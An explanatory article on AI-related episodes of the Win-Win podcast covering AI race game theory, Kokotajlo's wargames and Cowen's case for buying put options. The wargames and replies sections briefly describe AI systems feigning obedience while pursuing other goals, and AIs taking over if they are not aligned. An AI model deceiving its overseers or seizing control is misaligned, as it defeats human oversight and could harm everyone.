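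Kurganov took part in at least five episodes that touch on AI. Several deal with superintelligence, meaning AI that far exceeds human ability at nearly all intellectual tasks.

| Episode | Guest | AI topics | Evidence of Kurganov's part |
|---|---|---|---|
| 37, March 2025 | Tim Urban, writer | Superintelligence | Notes name him as an interviewer |
| 39, April 2025 | Daniel Kokotajlo, AI forecaster | Wargames, deception, policy | Credits list him as a host |
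| 45, July 2025 | Dominic Cummings, former UK government adviser | Making sense of events in the AI age | Notes name him as an interviewer |
| 48, October 2025 | Jim Rutt, complexity scientist | Machine consciousness, AI agents | Rutt names him; the notes do not |
| 51, January 2026 | Tyler Cowen, economist | Timelines, markets, persuasion | Notes call him "my occasional co-host" |

*Win-Win with Liv Boeree* credits Boeree as the only host of several more episodes on AI, including one with the heads of the Future of Life Institute and MIRI. The Rutt episode shows that the credits are incomplete, so Kurganov may have joined other episodes.

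The episode notes list topics and summarise the guests' views, but not Kurganov's. The title of his 2024 TRIGGERnometry appearance, *Will AI Destroy The World?*, does not reveal his answer either. No post on X or signed public statement setting out his views on AI is easy to find, though one may exist.

### Moloch and the race between AI developers

Moloch is the show's name for competition that pushes everyone toward a result nobody wants. The name comes from *Meditations on Moloch*, a 2014 essay by the blogger Scott Alexander. In the show's first episode, Boeree and Daniel Schmachtenberger, who works on global catastrophic risks, applied the idea to capitalism and then to AI development.

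Suppose developers A and B must each choose whether to race ahead or slow down for safety work. Each cell of the payoff table lists A's score, then B's, and higher scores are better. The scores are illustrative and do not come from the show.

| | B slows down | B races |
|---|---|---|
| **A slows down** | 3, 3 | 1, 4 |
| **A races** | 4, 1 | 2, 2 |

If B slows down, A scores 4 by racing and 3 by slowing down. If B races, A scores 2 by racing and 1 by slowing down. Racing is better for A either way, and the same is true for B. So both race and score 2 each, although they would have scored 3 each if both had slowed down. Game theorists call this a prisoner's dilemma. Neither developer has to be reckless or malicious for it to happen, which is the reason for the slogan about blaming the game.

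An agreement can help both sides here, unlike in poker, where no agreement can make the whole table richer. If a regulator took 2 points from anyone who raced, racing while the rival slowed down would score 2 instead of 4, and racing while the rival also raced would score 0 instead of 2. Slowing down would then be the better choice in both cases. But the regulator would have to detect and punish racing, which is difficult when the developers are in different countries.

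The result also depends on the scores. If racing alone would probably end in disaster for the winner too, its score might fall from 4 to 2 even without a regulator. Each developer would then slow down if it trusted the other to do the same, so reliable inspections could be enough. Someone who thinks AI is fairly safe might score a race above a slowdown because AI's benefits would arrive sooner, and then there would be no dilemma. Much of the disagreement about an AI race comes from disagreement about how dangerous AI is.

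### Rutt on addictive technology and growth

Jim Rutt, a former chairman of the Santa Fe Institute, which studies complex systems, makes a similar argument about the whole economy. In *Me on Liv Beoree's WinWin Podcast*, he recalls that the conversation began with addictive technology. He told Boeree and Kurganov that apps hook people with the same unpredictable rewards as slot machines. A friend at a large slot machine company had told him it employed 200 psychologists with doctorates. Competition makes this hard to stop, since a company that makes its app less addictive loses users' time to its rivals. Episode 34, from January 2025, also covered Boeree's own charity pledge and how to fix social media algorithms.

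Rutt calls the present system "Game A" and says it will destroy itself because it needs exponential growth on a finite planet. By his figures, the world had 650 million people in 1700, each consuming about a tenth as much as a person does today, so humanity's impact then was less than 1% of its current level. With about 8 billion people alive now, the figures give roughly 0.8%, which implies growth of about 1.5% a year. They do not show that consumption must keep growing at that rate, and Boeree devoted episode 44 to falling birth rates.

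Rutt's alternative, "Game B", includes extra currencies that enforce ecological limits. Buying bluefish, for example, would take "bluefish coins" as well as dollars. This would change the payoffs directly, because a fishing company could no longer profit from catching more than the limit. A cap on the computing power used to train AI would work similarly, although Rutt does not make that comparison in his account.

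Rutt stressed that intelligence and consciousness are different, and that a conscious machine would only loosely resemble a conscious human. He also proposed personal AI agents that filter what people read, and has built a prototype that sorts articles from 117 newsletters a day. Rutt does not report anything Kurganov said.

### Kokotajlo's wargames

Daniel Kokotajlo is a former OpenAI researcher who now leads the AI Futures Project, a nonprofit research group. The Win-Win Podcast episode *Wargames, Superintelligence & Quitting OpenAI* (2025) covers AI wargames for about 23 minutes and policy for about 20, according to its chapter list. Other chapters cover his resignation from OpenAI and his past predictions.

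A tabletop wargame resembles a role-playing game more than a computer simulation. In a typical AI version, players take roles such as the US president, the head of a leading AI company, the Chinese government and sometimes the AI systems themselves. A facilitator describes the starting situation, for example that one company has built an AI that can do its own research. Each round represents several weeks or months. The players negotiate and announce their moves, and the facilitator decides what happens, perhaps by rolling dice. The game ends after a fixed number of rounds or when one side wins.

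This allows for much more than the payoff table does. A government can seize a company, a rival can steal its AI, and allies can break their promises. Whoever plays the AI can also pretend to obey while pursuing another goal, the kind of deception that worries many safety researchers.

According to the episode notes, many of these games end with one person taking over the world. In a separate interview with Luisa Rodriguez, Kokotajlo argued that power might become so concentrated because whoever controls all the AIs will not need humans. Today a would-be dictator needs soldiers, officials and workers, any of whom may refuse to cooperate. Kokotajlo described a future in which one to five companies each run a million copies of one to three top AIs, so that about ten "minds" make almost every important decision. He added that nobody can yet choose the values of those minds, because researchers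 have not solved the alignment problem of making an AI reliably pursue the goals its developers intend. A human takeover of this kind therefore requires AIs that obey, and if they do not, the AIs themselves may end up in charge.

Wargames are useful for finding moves that nobody had considered, but they are weak evidence of how likely an outcome is. The facilitator's assumptions about how fast AI improves can largely determine the ending. Players also risk nothing, so they may gamble more than a real president would. The episode included a discussion of "hyperstition", the idea that a prediction can help make itself come true. A game in which the first to build superintelligence wins everything might encourage some players to race in real life.

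In July 2026, Kokotajlo's group called for delaying superintelligence to 2040, as Axios' *First look* (2026) reported. The group's researchers believe that people can slow superintelligence but not prevent it. The proposal is meant to move both developers in the payoff table from racing to slowing down, but it faces the same enforcement problem. Kokotajlo had returned to Win-Win in April 2026 to debate Dean Ball, a former AI adviser to Donald Trump, on whether governments or markets should control AI, with Boeree as the only credited host.

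### Cowen's challenge to people who fear AI

Tyler Cowen, an economist at George Mason University, appeared on the show in January 2026 as a sceptic. He thinks AI will change the economy more slowly than its abilities suggest, because people and institutions take time to adopt it. Sana's *AI will change everything, just not all at once* summarises a similar argument from him. He also thinks debates about AI risk pay too little attention to financial markets. Investors lose money when they ignore real dangers, so if a catastrophe were likely, some of them should be selling shares or buying protection, and market prices should reflect this.

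Boeree writes that she and Kurganov "debate" these views with Cowen, which suggests that they challenged him. She does not say in her notes which objections Kurganov raised or what he conceded. The segment on markets lasted just under eight minutes, and a longer one covered whether AI could become a "super persuader".

Cowen developed the market argument that August in *Mistakes in financial economics* (2026), a post on Marginal Revolution, the blog he co-founded. He advised anyone who fears AI to spend $5,000 or $10,000 a year on put options and keep the rest of their money in shares. A put gives its owner the right to sell at a fixed price until a fixed date. If that price is far below today's, the put is cheap and usually expires worthless, but it can pay many times its cost in a crash. Cowen suspects that people who refuse to buy puts do not really expect a disaster.

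### What the bet would pay

Suppose a pessimist thinks there is a 5% chance of an AI catastrophe each year. They spend $5,000 a year on puts that pay $150,000 if the catastrophe begins with a market crash and nothing if it does not. If *s* is the share of catastrophes that begin with a crash, then

EV = 0.05 × *s* × $150,000 − $5,000 = $7,500 × *s* − $5,000

Ordinary crashes would trigger the same payment. A 2% yearly chance of one adds $3,000 to the EV. All these numbers are illustrative.

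| Share of catastrophes that begin with a crash | EV per year, AI crashes only | EV per year, with ordinary crashes |
|---|---|---|
| All | +$2,500 | +$5,500 |
| Two-thirds | $0 | +$3,000 |
| One-fifth | −$3,500 | −$500 |

The pessimist is equally afraid of AI in every row, but the bet is good in only some of them. Refusing to buy puts is therefore poor evidence that someone is insincere, since they may expect a catastrophe that comes without warning or follows a boom. Cowen's challenge is much stronger against someone who expects years of visible AI disasters and still buys no protection.

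A positive EV in dollars is also not enough, because the money has to be useful. Insurance usually has a negative EV for buyers, who pay for it because money matters more after a loss. But $150,000 is worth little to someone with a month to live. The puts are most valuable if AI causes a severe crisis that humanity survives, as in many of the outcomes people fear.

### Replies to Cowen

The journalist Tom Chivers, whom Cowen quotes, expects AI to boost the economy enormously but sees a real chance that it kills everyone. He concludes that betting against shares would lose money in a boom and be pointless if everyone dies. Cowen answers that an investor can buy a small number of puts and still profit from a boom with the rest of the portfolio. He also thinks that most disasters would alarm people well before the end, leaving time to sell the puts.

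Others reply that AIs would control all infrastructure before anyone began to worry. In *Adding to the barrel of finance fallacies* (Marginal Revolution, 2026), Cowen points out that these people are already worried, and asks why they are so confident if future evidence will not persuade anyone else. That is a fair question for anyone who expects a series of worsening incidents, but a person may instead fear a sudden takeover because of a theoretical argument about how a deceptive AI would behave. If that argument is right, there would be few public warnings.

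Cowen adds that a buyer who dies suddenly has lost nothing that matters, since the buyer paid for the puts out of savings. This is true, but it applies only to sudden death. If no crash comes, a buyer who lives still pays $5,000 a year, or $50,000 over ten years.

Matthew Yglesias gives a different answer in *The economy could survive a downtick in A.I* (2026). He writes that the investment advice he got from people worried about AI safety was mostly optimistic, such as "buy Nvidia", and that it paid off well. Cowen dismisses such bets because shares tend to earn a normal return even when the buyer's theory is wrong. Nvidia's rise supports the claim that AI would become important, and it suggests that investors were slow to recognise this. The fear of catastrophe also depends on that claim, but Nvidia's rise does not show that AI is dangerous.

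### Share prices and interest rates

Calm share prices are weaker evidence than Cowen suggests, because investors' hopes for AI can outweigh their fears about it. If investors see a 90% chance that shares will double and a 10% chance that they will become worthless, the expected value of a share is still 1.8 times its present price. Prices could therefore rise sharply even while investors take the danger seriously.

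Falling prices are ambiguous too. Cowen himself wrote in summer 2026 that he was not especially worried when an AI-focused hedge fund lost $35 billion in two weeks. Investors may sell AI shares because they expect lower profits, which have little to do with extinction and might even slow AI development.

Interest rates may be a better signal. Basil Halperin, an economist at the University of Virginia, discussed on the Future of Life Institute's podcast why they might rise if markets expected AI to transform the economy. People who expect to be much richer have less reason to save, and so do people who expect to die. Both groups also have more reason to borrow. Less saving and more borrowing push up the real interest rate, which is the rate after inflation. A simple version of a textbook formula is

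Real interest rate ≈ impatience + expected growth + yearly risk of extinction

With 1% for impatience, 2% growth and no risk of extinction, the rate is 3%. Adding a 5% yearly risk of extinction raises it to 8%, and so does raising growth to 7% with no risk of extinction. Because expecting either an AI boom or an AI catastrophe raises the rate, low rates would be evidence against both, but high rates would not show which one investors expected.

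Even low rates would not settle the question. Most households do not adjust their savings to forecasts about AI. Some who do might save more if they expect AI to take their jobs and leave the gains to people who own shares. Professional traders could in principle correct the rate, but fund managers have little reason to bet on extinction, because they could not collect if it happened and would probably be fired otherwise.
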